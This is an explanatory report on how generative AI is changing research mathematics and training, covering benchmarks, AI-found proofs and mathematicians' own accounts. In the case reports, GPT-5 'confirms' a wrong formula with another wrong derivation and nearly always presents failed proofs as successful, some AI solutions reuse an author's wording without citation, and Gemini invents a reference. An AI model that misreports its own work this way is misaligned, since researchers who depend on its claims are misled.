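# Generative AI and research mathematicians: effects on practice and training, and the dispute over deskilling

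## How mathematicians work and train, and what AI can now prove

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Many research mathematicians began using it in 2025, at first mostly to find references, check drafts and do routine calculations. In 2026 it began to settle open problems, which are precisely stated questions that nobody has answered. That November, a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers.

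Some mathematicians expect generative AI to erode the skills their subject depends on, while others find that it lets them do more and better mathematics. Judging between these views requires some idea of how mathematicians work, how they train, and what AI could prove when each side was speaking.

### What a research mathematician does

Mathematicians produce proofs. A proof derives a statement, step by logical step, from statements already established, and the proven statement is called a theorem. Finding a proof can take months or years, and mathematicians spend most of that time on work that doesn't look much like deduction.

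In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if n points are placed on a flat surface. A mathematician working on this question will read earlier results and then try small cases. Three points can form an equilateral triangle with sides one unit long, which gives three pairs. Four points give at most five pairs, from two such triangles that share a side. Working through cases like these may lead to a lemma, a smaller result that helps prove a larger theorem. For example, for any two points P and Q, at most two other points lie one unit from both, because those points must be on both the circle of radius one around P and the circle of radius one around Q, and two different circles cross at most twice.

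The lemma implies an upper bound on the number of unit distances. If each point has d neighbours at distance one, then each point links about d²/2 pairs of neighbours, and all n points together link about nd²/2 pairs. The sheet holds only about n²/2 pairs, and by the lemma at most two points can link each pair. So d² is at most about 2n, and the number of unit distances, nd/2, grows no faster than n to the power 3/2. This bound is proven, but Erdős conjectured that the true maximum was far lower, barely above n, and for eighty years nobody could prove him right or wrong.

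Mathematicians also choose which questions to work on, and this is perhaps the larger part of the job. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) divide research into choosing questions, building theories in which to approach them, and proving the answers. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes. Perelman proved it only after Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Hamilton had invented a dynamics for how they change.

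Then the proof has to convince other people. The author writes it up, gives talks on it and sends it to a journal, whose editor asks specialists to referee it, unpaid and mostly without credit. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at the July 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao (2026) counts five stages between an open problem and a textbook. Somebody finds a proof, somebody verifies it, the authors explain it clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and the result enters the standard theory in the form that students learn. Tao thinks the last stage is the slowest and the most valuable. Proof digestion is a convenient name for everything between checking a proof and the community understanding it, including talks, surveys, simplifications and textbooks.

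### Doctoral training and first papers

A doctorate takes between three and six years, depending on the country, and much of it is apprenticeship. The student begins with textbooks and exercises that have known answers, then reads research papers line by line and fills in the omitted steps. The supervisor then proposes a small problem, such as extending a known theorem to a slightly wider case or working out an example that nobody has bothered with. Choosing the problem takes judgement, because a beginner should be able to solve it within some months but still get stuck along the way. The student then works on harder problems with less help, until they can find problems alone.

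Mathematicians also learn by getting stuck on other people's papers. Tao reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young, and says that struggling through such texts helped him understand how Bourgain thought. Human authors leave signs of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down.

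AI disrupts this arrangement at the start of research training. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, which draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians at the same congress, notes that AI is becoming able to solve the kind of tractable problem that supervisors give graduate students.

Those problems also lead to first papers, which help people get jobs. Most new PhDs spend some years in temporary postdoctoral posts before they can hope for a permanent one. Early-career researchers (graduate students and postdocs) may have only a handful of papers, so a single strong one matters a lot. It matters much less if someone else publishes the result first, which mathematicians call scooping. *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026) describes the problems that AI solved in the weeks before the congress, including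 the long-standing Jacobian conjecture, which it disproved with a counterexample short enough to fit in a tweet. Howlett writes that a few months earlier, any one of these results would have brought a young mathematician a prominent publication and a tenure-track job, which normally becomes permanent.

Hiring committees read a paper partly for its theorem and partly as evidence about its author. A hard proof used to show that its author had the skill to find hard proofs. Tao argues more generally that the goals of mathematics used to advance together, so solving problems could serve as a proxy for understanding, training and the other goals. The proxy fails once people can solve problems without advancing those other goals.

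### Language models and proof assistants

Most of the AI systems discussed in this report are large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on text and answer written requests, including requests for proofs. An LLM usually gives its proof in ordinary mathematical prose, which can read well even when it contains an error. Researchers often run an LLM inside a harness, a program that breaks the problem into steps, calls the model many times and checks the work.

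A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the most important one here. Rewriting an ordinary proof in such a language is called formalization, and people have done it slowly by hand for years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London is formalizing the proof of Fermat's last theorem, which is about 130 pages long and was accepted by mathematicians long ago, according to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*. LLMs now do a good deal of this translation.

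The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four conditions for verifying a proof in Lean. The formal statement must match what mathematicians mean by the theorem. The code must compile without errors. The theorem the code proves must be exactly that formal statement. Finally, Lean's kernel, the core program that checks the logic, must accept the proof, and in this case several independently written checkers accepted it too. A proof can meet all four conditions without anyone understanding why the theorem is true.

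### Augmentation and deskilling

Augmentation is the use of AI that lets a mathematician do more or better work while keeping or improving their own skill. A mathematician who writes twice as many papers with AI and understands less of each has become more productive but doesn't meet this definition. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, described to Understanding AI a use that is more likely to qualify. Learning tools from an unfamiliar area used to mean facing a 500-page textbook that might be irrelevant. Now AI directs him to the results he needs, and he says he reads those with more focus and motivation.

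Deskilling is the loss of skill through reliance on a tool. People use the word for three different problems, and those who argue about it often mean different ones.

Skill decay occurs when experts get worse at a task after they stop practising it. An analyst has suffered skill decay if, after leaving every estimate to an LLM for two years, they can't tell without it which standard inequality will work.

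Failure to form skill means that a learner never acquires an ability because the tool did the work that would have taught it. A student might ask an LLM for the n-to-the-3/2 bound above, follow every line of the answer, and a month later not notice that a new problem needs the same counting method.

A field loses collective expertise when too few people are left who understand its results, even though the results are on record. For example, the last person able to explain the theorems about some family of surfaces could retire when every one of those theorems is in a database with its Lean proof.

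Something similar happened long before AI. Early in his career, Thurston proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. But he was much less successful at communicating the ideas behind them, and other mathematicians left the area. Understanding AI retells this story from Thurston's 1994 essay alongside a recent worry of the mathematician Timothy Gowers that mathematics could end up with a vastly larger literature and no community of experts who share an understanding of it.

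In the foliations story, people left the field, but nobody lost any skill. So a test showing that working mathematicians have kept their skills would be evidence against skill decay, but it wouldn't settle what will happen to their fields. It would also have little bearing on students, who haven't yet acquired those skills.

### From olympiad problems to research questions

Claims about what AI can do in mathematics become outdated within months. In February 2026, Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. By September, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson no longer expected that anyone would ever again need him to prove a theorem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). Both views were reasonable at the time. For the same reason, interviews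 and experiments on AI and mathematical skill need to be cited with their dates.

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students. That was enough for the silver-medal standard. In July 2025, several AI models reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of that year's six problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) identifies this as the turning point, because mathematicians who had dismissed the models then began to try them. Olympiad problems are still puzzles with known answers, though, which makes them good tests for students.

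First Proof aimed to test AI on questions closer to research. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own work, mostly from lemmas in larger works. They had solved each one in roughly five pages or less but had never put the answers online, so the answers could not have been in a model's training data or be found by searching. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might create and settle a few such questions a year. The team encrypted its answers, let anyone try the questions with any AI system for about a week, and released the answers on 13 February.

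AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems, counting all entrants together, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. The result was striking but hard to interpret, because the organizers had set no rules for taking part and did no formal grading. Some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and in some cases nobody could tell how much a mathematician had guided the model.

The organizers ran the next round themselves, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports. They gave ten new problems to four AI systems, allowed each system 24 hours with no human help, and sent the anonymous solutions to about thirty specialists, who refereed them much as they would for a journal. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. On a problem about random differential equations,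 one system impressed the referees by finding an approach unlike the human one. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

The referees complained that the AI solutions tended to give meticulous detail on routine steps and too little on the hardest ones, which is the reverse of what a learner needs. They also complained that several solutions to one problem took wording, and even labels, from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it.

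A third batch of ten problems followed in October. First Proof (2026) reported that the best entrant, an academic harness running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and that at least one system solved each problem. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven, for a total of $36. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions.

All three batches test whether AI can prove statements that someone else has chosen. As of June, the organizers had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions, work they consider at least as important as proof.

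### Open problems that AI solved in 2026

The First Proof questions had human answers, if unpublished ones. From May 2026 AI also settled famous questions that had none.

- May: an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, so the number of pairs one unit apart can outgrow n by a fixed power of n, for arbitrarily large n.
- 1 August: OpenAI released ten results on long-standing problems, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and the first proof that non-sofic groups exist, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* prices the computing needed to find all ten at roughly $2,000.
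- 8 September: OpenAI's models proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", a million-dollar problem according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), and a dispute over authorship broke out at once.
- 6 October: OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, with 63% of the problems solved in full and special cases solved for another 27%, by the figures in Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026).
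- 20 November: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude.

Many of the 700 October papers share a problem with another paper, so the model solved fewer than 700 problems. It had tried about 4,000 and failed on most of them. Even so, one of the papers proved that the zeta function, whose zeros are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of fixed width. Six weeks later, a proof of the full hypothesis superseded that result.

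Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors. His paper *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also offers a guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still rests the central inequality on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright, though these gaps are in the guide, not in the Lean proof. In July, Tao had told the congress that mathematics was very close to having a major result that computers had verified and no human could explain.

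## Mathematicians' own reports of research done with AI

Alpöge's proof is an extreme case. Most mathematicians who try an LLM in their research give it a smaller task, and they have no Lean proof to rely on when the answer looks doubtful. A few have written down what they asked, what the LLM produced and what they had to repair. Three of these accounts, followed by Alpöge's own, cover September 2025 to November 2026.

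### Prompting GPT-5 towards a theorem

On 20 August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck announced on X that GPT-5 Pro had improved a known bound in convex optimization within minutes. Many non-specialists saw this as a historic moment. Ernest Ryu, an expert in the field, thought that an experienced researcher could have found an equivalent result in a few hours.

Diez, da Maia and Nourdin (2025), three mathematicians at the University of Luxembourg, tested GPT-5 in an area where they would notice its mistakes. Almost twenty years earlier, Nourdin had helped invent the method their problem required. *Mathematical research with GPT-5* reproduces their conversations with the model.

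The sum of many small independent random effects usually has a distribution close to a bell curve, and probabilists want to know when the same holds for more complicated random quantities. The quantities in this experiment are sums of many products of p Gaussian noise terms, where p is called the order. In 2005 Nualart and Peccati proved that for quantities of one fixed order, scaled to have variance 1, the distribution approaches the bell curve as long as the average of the fourth power approaches 3, which is its value for the bell curve.

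In 2025 three other mathematicians extended this to the sum of two such quantities, one of odd order and one of even order. Their theorem guarantees that the sum approaches the bell curve but does not show how fast. Diez and colleagues wanted a rate, a problem they call open only in the sense that nobody had looked at it. Under the bound they obtained, the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event differ by at most √(6κ), where κ is the amount by which the average fourth power exceeds 3. If the average fourth power is 3.0006, for example, κ is 0.0006 and no probability is off by more than 0.06.

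They first pointed GPT-5 to the 2025 theorem and to lecture notes on the method, and asked for a version with a rate that depended only on κ. Three minutes later they had a generally correct statement and a proof that used the right tools. The proof splits κ for the sum of the two quantities, X and Y, into three parts. Because one order is odd and the other even, κ for the sum equals κ for X, plus κ for Y, plus six times the covariance of X² and Y², which measures how much the two squares tend to be large together. None of these parts can be negative, so when the total is small they are all small, and this forces the sum towards the bell curve.

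The mathematicians then asked for every detail. The longer version contained a wrong formula for the covariance. When they asked GPT-5 to check it, the model produced a new derivation in under a minute, also wrong, with a remark that this confirmed the formula. GPT-5 corrected the error only after they pointed to the exact identity they thought was false and asked why it should hold. The correct identity has extra terms for the overlap between X and Y.

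In the simplest case, where X and Y are the same standard Gaussian variable, the covariance of their squares is the average fourth power, 3, minus 1, which is 2. The faulty formula gives 1. Diez and colleagues write that the mistake could have invalidated the whole proof. But the missing terms are never negative, so the inequality that relied on the covariance still held, and one more prompt produced a correct proof of it.

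Next they attached one of Nourdin's old papers as a model of style and asked for a complete article, ready to submit. The running times shown for GPT-5's replies, from the first prompt to the draft article, add up to twelve minutes.

The published article still has two slips, which three specialists reading for errors did not catch. One line of the proof gives the variances of Y and Z where it should give those of X and Y. GPT-5 had called the two pieces Y and Z, but the article calls them X and Y and uses Z for their sum. Near the end, the inequalities bound a certain variance by κ(X) + κ(Y) + 12C, where C is the covariance. Since κ for the sum is κ(X) + κ(Y) + 6C, the variance is at most 2κ. The article has 3/2 κ instead, and the 6 in √(6κ) comes from that line. The theorem is still true, because one of the terms in the proof is uncorrelated with the others, and using this gives a constant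 smaller than 6.

GPT-5 had also been asked for closing remarks, in which it suggested trying noise that isn't Gaussian. The authors thought this a natural idea but not an extraordinary one, and opened a new session on Poisson noise, which describes random counts. GPT-5 correctly found that the formula for κ gains two more terms. It missed that the covariance still can't be negative, so it added an unnecessary assumption to the theorem. The authors asked whether anything in a paper they had supplied would settle the sign of the covariance, and the reply began "Short answer: no". They replied with the number of an equation in that paper, and GPT-5 used the equation to derive that the covariance can't be negative. At their request, it then restated the theorem without the extra assumption. It also found an example showing that the theorem can fail without the remaining assumptions.

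Diez and colleagues conclude that the AI's role was to carry out their prompts. They chose the question and the papers that contained the tools, caught the error in the first half, and knew where to find the missing fact in the second. Working with GPT-5 felt to them like working with a junior assistant, and it didn't save them time because they had to verify everything.

They foresee a flood of technically correct but only moderately interesting papers like their own, which would make original work harder to notice. They also worry that doctoral students who immediately get a correct but shallow argument from an AI may miss what they would have learned from their mistakes on a first problem. The task they gave GPT-5 was much like such a problem, but their experiment involved no students, so the effect on students is a prediction.

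### Techniques the author did not know

By October 2025 Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, had been stuck for some time on the problem in Dobriban (2025), *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*. A sample is drawn from an unknown density, a curve showing how likely each value is, but something shifts the points by a typical distance of at most ε before the statistician sees them. The task is to estimate the height of the original curve at a given place. Dobriban wanted the minimax rate, meaning the error of the best possible method in the worst possible case, and in particular how it depends on ε.

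He and a co-author, Chao, had started on such questions around February 2021. In August 2023 they published a lower and an upper bound that didn't match. For data on a line, a density with limited slope and a shift of 0.001, their bounds put the squared error between 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constants and the effect of sample size. They didn't know which bound to improve, and simulations were little help. The correct value is about 0.004, so both bounds needed improving.

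Dobriban would paste the theorem and its proof into GPT-5 Pro, ask for a better bound, wait up to 25 minutes and check the answer by hand. Both ideas that closed the gap came from the model.

The estimator used for the upper bound takes a weighted average of the data near the chosen location. Shifting the data changes this average, and the old proof bounded the change as if every point moved where the weighting curve is steepest. GPT-5 proposed averaging the slope along the straight line from each point's old position to its new one, which gives a smaller bound on the change.

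The lower bound requires two densities that differ noticeably at the chosen place even though a small shift turns one into the other. The old proof overestimated the shift. GPT-5 suggested the Benamou-Brenier formulation, which treats the shift as a fluid flowing from one density to the other. Any such flow gives an upper bound on the size of the shift, so a well-chosen flow shows that the shift is small. Dobriban was not familiar with this technique. He writes that he would have called GPT-5's contributions "creative" if they had come from a human.

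The model was less reliable on details, even in the conversation where this second idea first appeared. Fluid has to move faster where there is less of it, so a low density should raise the cost. GPT-5's formula multiplies by the lowest density, whereas the lemma Dobriban eventually states correctly divides by it.

Other errors took him much longer. The upper bound depends on the existence of a rule that sends each original point to one definite new position. GPT-5 cited a textbook for this, but when Dobriban read the passage, he saw that it covered only ordinary Euclidean distance, while his theorem allowed other distances. He found a second book hard to use because it was so general, and eventually found the right statement in a 1996 paper. The argument also needs the density to stay bounded while the points travel, which Dobriban calls the toughest part. GPT-5 repeatedly failed to find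 a proof or a reference for it. Dobriban then noticed a similar argument in geometry and sketched a proof, which the AI completed.

The project took hundreds of queries. GPT-5 nearly always presented its proofs as successful, whether or not they were, and when Dobriban reported a mistake, he typically got a longer and more complicated repair. This could go on for many rounds, and for some claims he had to decide himself to stop.

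Dobriban had about fifteen years of experience in mathematical research, and he thinks it would be "effectively impossible" to use current tools properly for advanced work without the skills that such long training gives. His own difficulties support this view, since only a trained reader would notice that a cited theorem is about the wrong kind of distance. But he knew only the basics of optimal transport, the field that both ideas came from, and his training let him check and finish arguments that he had not been able to find. He grants that specialists in the field may find the ideas standard.

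He estimates that a few weeks with GPT-5 replaced several months of work. He writes that to reach the same proofs unaided, he and his co-author would have had to read the literature, learn the tools and see how they applied. Some of the time he saved would therefore have been spent learning, though he still did a fair amount of that learning because the references were wrong.

### Understanding as the bottleneck

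*Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2026) describes the ordinary weeks of research that a report on a single successful project leaves out. Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, wrote the notes in August 2026, a year after a first version, and expects other people's experience to differ from his. He now uses LLMs fairly often but doesn't think they speed up his research by more than about 15%. He says the main bottleneck is his own understanding of the mathematics, which depends mostly on how long he has thought about it, alone or with other mathematicians.

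If coding, drawing diagrams and searching the literature take up 13% of a mathematician's time, a tool that reduced this to nothing would let the same research take 87% as long, a speed-up of 15%. A better tool for those tasks couldn't add anything further. This makes the figure easier to believe, since Pixton gets most of his benefit from tasks like these and says that they never took a large share of his time.

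He does save time on them. He describes a computation in plain English, a coding agent carries it out, and he checks the result no more than he would check his own code. In 2025 he suspected that every connected network has a natural space of polynomials whose dimension is the number of its spanning trees, the smallest sets of links that still connect every point. Keyword search is little use for a question like that, but a search by meaning brought him very close to what he wanted.

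An LLM that improved his understanding would help him more. He finds that LLMs explain other people's papers badly. They either bury the important details among trivial ones or shorten the paper until the summary is false or meaningless, and a reader can miss a condition that the theorem needs. First Proof's referees similarly complained that AI proofs give detail mainly on the routine steps.

LLMs are more useful to him as a check on his own thinking. He might half remember a fact about convex polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons, and ask whether it has a standard proof or an easy counterexample. He has to write a self-contained question, and a serious answer can take up to three hours, so he tends to ask when he is about to take a break. Often writing the question clears up the matter and he doesn't need the reply.

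Pixton hasn't found LLMs particularly useful for solving his own research problems. He counts the disproof of the unit distance conjecture among his favourite examples of what AI had achieved by then, but he thinks such successes hide a low success rate on hard problems. OpenAI's October release later supported this view to some extent, since the model had failed on most of the problems it attempted. Many of Pixton's own questions are also open-ended, such as finding a good formula for some quantity or a nice description of some structure. LLMs seem to have more trouble with these than with proving or disproving a given statement.

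In one case Pixton asked an LLM to prove a statement by an approach he had chosen. The answer had four substantial steps. The first contained a small observation he hadn't made. Each of the other three relied on a very believable lemma with a sketchy or incorrect justification. Pixton cared about the result, so he spent a few days trying to understand the lemmas and get the LLM to fix them, then gave up and replaced all three with a better argument of his own. He writes that in hindsight he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.

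Pixton says that in 2026 some of his interactions with LLMs became a net gain for his understanding, though still a small one.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Three months after Pixton's notes, Levent Alpöge described a collaboration in which the AI went well beyond what he knew. He works at Anthropic, so he was also describing his employer's product. Anthropic celebrated its stock market listing on 19 November 2026, according to a photo caption in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), and Alpöge announced the proof the next day. He has acknowledged that the timing invites a cynical reading, which he says is false. His employment does not affect whether the proof is correct, since Lean settles that. It matters more for his description of who did what, which outsiders have no comparable way to check.

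*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes Alpöge as a serious number theorist and a junior fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows. Alpöge says that as a student he planned to work on this problem decades later, and tried to get to know every tool he might one day have to recognize in it.

The proof builds on Stepanov's solution of an easier related problem about counting points on curves over finite number systems. Stepanov limited the number of points by using a polynomial with repeated zeros at them. If a polynomial of degree 100 is zero at every point you want to count on a line, there are at most 100 such points. If it has a tenfold zero at each of them, there are at most 10. Finding repeated zeros involves derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

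*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge on how he and Claude got round this. Alpöge was moving towards combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. This led to chains of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another. Each lift plays the role of some multiplicity. Claude suggested making the chain about √X lifts long for primes up to X, which means about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million.

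Alpöge expected that idea alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he says there were tens like it. He writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He had little mastery of the kind of mathematics used later in the argument.

The timeline that Mowshowitz cites covers six weeks, beginning on 6 October with a result that OpenAI announced that day and ending on 16 November with the generalized hypothesis. Alpöge had Claude compile it, so the record of the collaboration comes partly from the AI.

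This proof was too long for anyone to check by reading, so Lean checked it, whereas the two earlier projects depended on an author who knew where to look for a mistake. Claude did much worse at explaining the proof. Its prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it unfit to post. He expected a massive simplification, perhaps immediately. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

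Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so they now hope the proof contains new ideas that work elsewhere. Four days after the announcement, Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was too long, broad and rough for anyone to say whether it did.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) objects to the idea, common on social media, that AI solved the problem alone. He thinks current AI could not have, because the solution needed months of extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Alpöge's account supports the part about guidance, at least for the early stages. But it doesn't show whether Claude would have failed without him, or whether a less gifted guide would have been enough.

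### How the human share changed

In all four reports, a person chose the main question, but the AI's part in finding ideas grew a great deal between the first and the last. GPT-5 combined tools from papers that Diez and colleagues had given it. About a month later, it suggested a technique to Dobriban from outside his expertise. A year after that, Claude proposed steps in a field Alpöge hadn't mastered.

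Pixton doesn't fit this progression. He wrote most of a year after Dobriban, with better models available, but got less out of them. Dobriban and Alpöge each had a precise statement to aim at, while many of Pixton's questions don't have one. So the kind of question seems to matter about as much as the date, though four people in four fields are too few to separate the two effects.

Checking made up much of the mathematicians' work until Lean took it over. Dobriban and Pixton each spent days on details that an LLM had glossed over, while Alpöge could leave such details to Lean. He says that he presented a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it, and that he will do his best to understand it and explain it to others. Under the definition of augmentation given earlier, his case cannot be classified until he has done so.

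The mathematicians who write such reports are not a random sample. Diez and colleagues were reacting to a viral claim. Dobriban says that his note adds "another example to the list" of successes. A mathematician who spends a month working with an LLM and proves nothing is much less likely to write a report. Pixton's account is useful partly because he had no major success to describe. Alpöge was writing about the biggest success of all, which was achieved with his employer's model.

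The reports also lack any comparison with the same work done without AI. Diez and colleagues think that GPT-5 slowed them down, Dobriban thinks that it saved him months, and Pixton puts his gain at 15% or less. Each estimate relies on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. Dobriban had worked on his problem for more than two years without solving it, but that period is not a fair comparison because in October 2025 he started from a draft that already had both bounds in it, with proofs whose weak steps the model could replace. None of the mathematicians tested whether their own ability to find proofs had changed.

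A separate attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis happens to offer a rough comparison. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a proof without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. The manuscript is 940 pages long, and according to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If the proof holds up, it will show that a person could prove the hypothesis unaided in 2026, but not how long Alpöge would have needed without AI.

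## An interview study and a study of proof formalization

Two 2025 studies looked at mathematicians who, unlike Dobriban and Alpöge, had nothing to announce. In one, an interviewer asked thirty mathematicians how they work. In the other, researchers surveyed people who formalize proofs and recorded the screens of seven people while they formalized proofs.

### Thirty interviews about daily work

*The Social Proof*, which appeared in December 2025, describes interviews held that year with thirty mathematicians. They ranged from doctoral students to emeritus professors and worked in fields from probability to algebraic geometry. The interviewer had grown tired of inflated claims about AI, such as an announcement that a model had solved open problems of Erdős when it had only found existing solutions in the literature.

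The questionnaire has twelve prompts, and only the last two are directly about AI or automation. Most ask about a recent event, such as the last time the person started on a new problem or the last lemma they had to search for. This is sensible, since people remember one occasion better than they can estimate their habits. The technique comes from product design, where interviewers use it to find out what annoys potential customers, and it may have skewed the results toward tedious tasks. One prompt, for example, asks about the last time the mathematician thought a task so tedious that a machine should help.

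The mathematicians' problems came from a remark in a seminar, an odd piece of notation in a paper or a conversation in a corridor, and rarely from a systematic search. Julien Sabin of the University of Rennes said that "two people at a blackboard can go much further than one alone". Olivier Dudas of the Institut de Mathématiques de Marseille said that ideas may sit in his head for weeks or months before he sees what they are good for.

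Once they had an idea, they had to check whether someone had already proved it, which was often miserable. A control theorist in Paris gave the example of looking for versions of the Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem in which the equation may jump over time. The theorem guarantees that a differential equation has exactly one solution from a given starting point. English-language textbooks often call it Picard–Lindelöf, and results that allow jumps tend to appear under Carathéodory's name, so a search for "Cauchy–Lipschitz" can miss the papers he wants.

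Dudas had this trouble when he joined a group working on automorphic forms, some distance from his own field of representation theory. A postdoc suggested a tool called the theta correspondence, but keyword searches for it found nothing useful. The papers they eventually relied on used different symbols for familiar objects, and Dudas had to translate them into his own mathematical language and rebuild the arguments himself.

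AI had already become useful for such searches. Thomas Bitoun, a professor in Shanghai, had asked experts without success for the source of a conjectural statement attributed to Jean-Pierre Serre. Gemini's Deep Research found it, but the same answer also included a reference that didn't exist.

Besides searching, the mathematicians used AI to turn handwritten notes into LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, and to produce small diagrams and simulation scripts. They also gave it technical lemmas, which the interviewer describes as statements that require so little conceptual background that a graduate student from a neighbouring field could understand the question. A model might find the key step in a lemma's proof and then drop a term between one line and the next. Thomas Leblé of the French research organization CNRS complained that every small correction in a chat window produced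 a new text that he had to check again.

None of the twelve prompts is about what mathematicians would refuse to hand over. The conclusion that AI was taking over the friction around research, but not approaching the act of discovery, is therefore the interviewer's interpretation of the conversations. Some of the answers do support it, because the mathematicians would still do the understanding themselves. Bitoun would happily leave tedious lemmas to a proof assistant, but he won't believe a statement just because a computer has verified it. It also has to make sense to him. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who works near Paris and in Geneva, would like AI to rewrite proofs in a denser or more explicit style so that he could read them more easily.

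The interviewer acknowledges that the study was not pre-registered. Pre-registration means publishing the questions, how participants will be chosen and how their answers will be analysed before collecting any data, so that readers can check whether the researchers picked their conclusions afterwards. Here one person chose whom to interview and worked out the themes from the answers. The article also gives no counts, so when it describes some tasks as "routinely delegated" to AI, this could mean 10 or 25 of the 30 mathematicians.

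Thirty people would be a small sample even if the article gave counts. If one mathematician in twenty had been handing a central part of their research to AI, a random sample of thirty would have included none of them about a fifth of the time. The sample was probably not random, since six of the eight mathematicians quoted in the article work at least partly in France. None of the eight is identified as a doctoral student.

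That last gap matters for deskilling. An established mathematician loses nothing by no longer typing LaTeX, but technical lemmas resemble the small problems on which students learn to prove things. People also learn a new field by doing what Dudas did with those unfamiliar papers. The experts interviewed regarded some of this work as friction, but the interviews didn't measure anyone's skill, so they can't show whether a student who skips the same work learns less.

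The article predicted tools for search and understanding in the near future, and no "ultimate prover", but that forecast was outdated five months later, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The article's description of ordinary use still fits at least one mathematician. Pixton wrote in August 2026 that he still got most of his benefit from code, literature searches and formatting. When he prepares a talk, he writes a paragraph for each slide, puts layout instructions in brackets and has a coding agent produce the slides. If an LLM gives him a long proof, he may not try very hard to check it.

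### What people wanted from AI in formalization

Samuel Le Fourn, one of the thirty, suggested that mathematicians might stop producing new results for a while and formalize everything they already know. Formalization was an obvious task for AI. In 2024 interviews by the research group Epoch AI, Terence Tao imagined explaining a proof to a proof assistant that would help formalize it. He thought such abilities could be useful in developing proofs within about five years.

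Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, studied how people were using AI to formalize proofs in 2025. Between 27 October and 25 November they ran a survey and advertised it on X, through mathematics departments and through professors who teach Lean. They received 40 replies and dropped nine because the respondents had no experience of formalization or had not given substantial answers.

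The remaining 31 are unlikely to be typical mathematicians. In *Survey on AI Tools in Mathematics*, Li (2025) invited members of the Lean community's online chat to take part, posting in a channel about machine learning for theorem proving and offering a draw for three $30 gift cards. The notice welcomed people who don't use AI, but they have less reason to read that channel.

Respondents described in their own words how they would like to work in future, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. Of the 27 who gave meaningful answers, 19 wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, but only 11 mentioned using it to discover proofs. Eighteen wanted to keep high-level creative or strategic control, and another four wanted never to use AI. Among those who mentioned AI in formalization, only a third wanted it to do the whole job.

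These numbers are less certain than they look. Nobody had to say yes or no to AI in proof discovery, so the 16 people who didn't mention it may have objected to the idea or not thought of it. Even if the 27 had been a random sample, a count of 11 would mean the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 59%.

The most common complaint was unreliability, and it came largely from people who used AI anyway. Nearly three quarters of those who used AI sometimes or always were frustrated by its unreliability. Some also disliked the style of the code or found that the tools didn't fit the way they worked.

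### Seven people formalizing six problems

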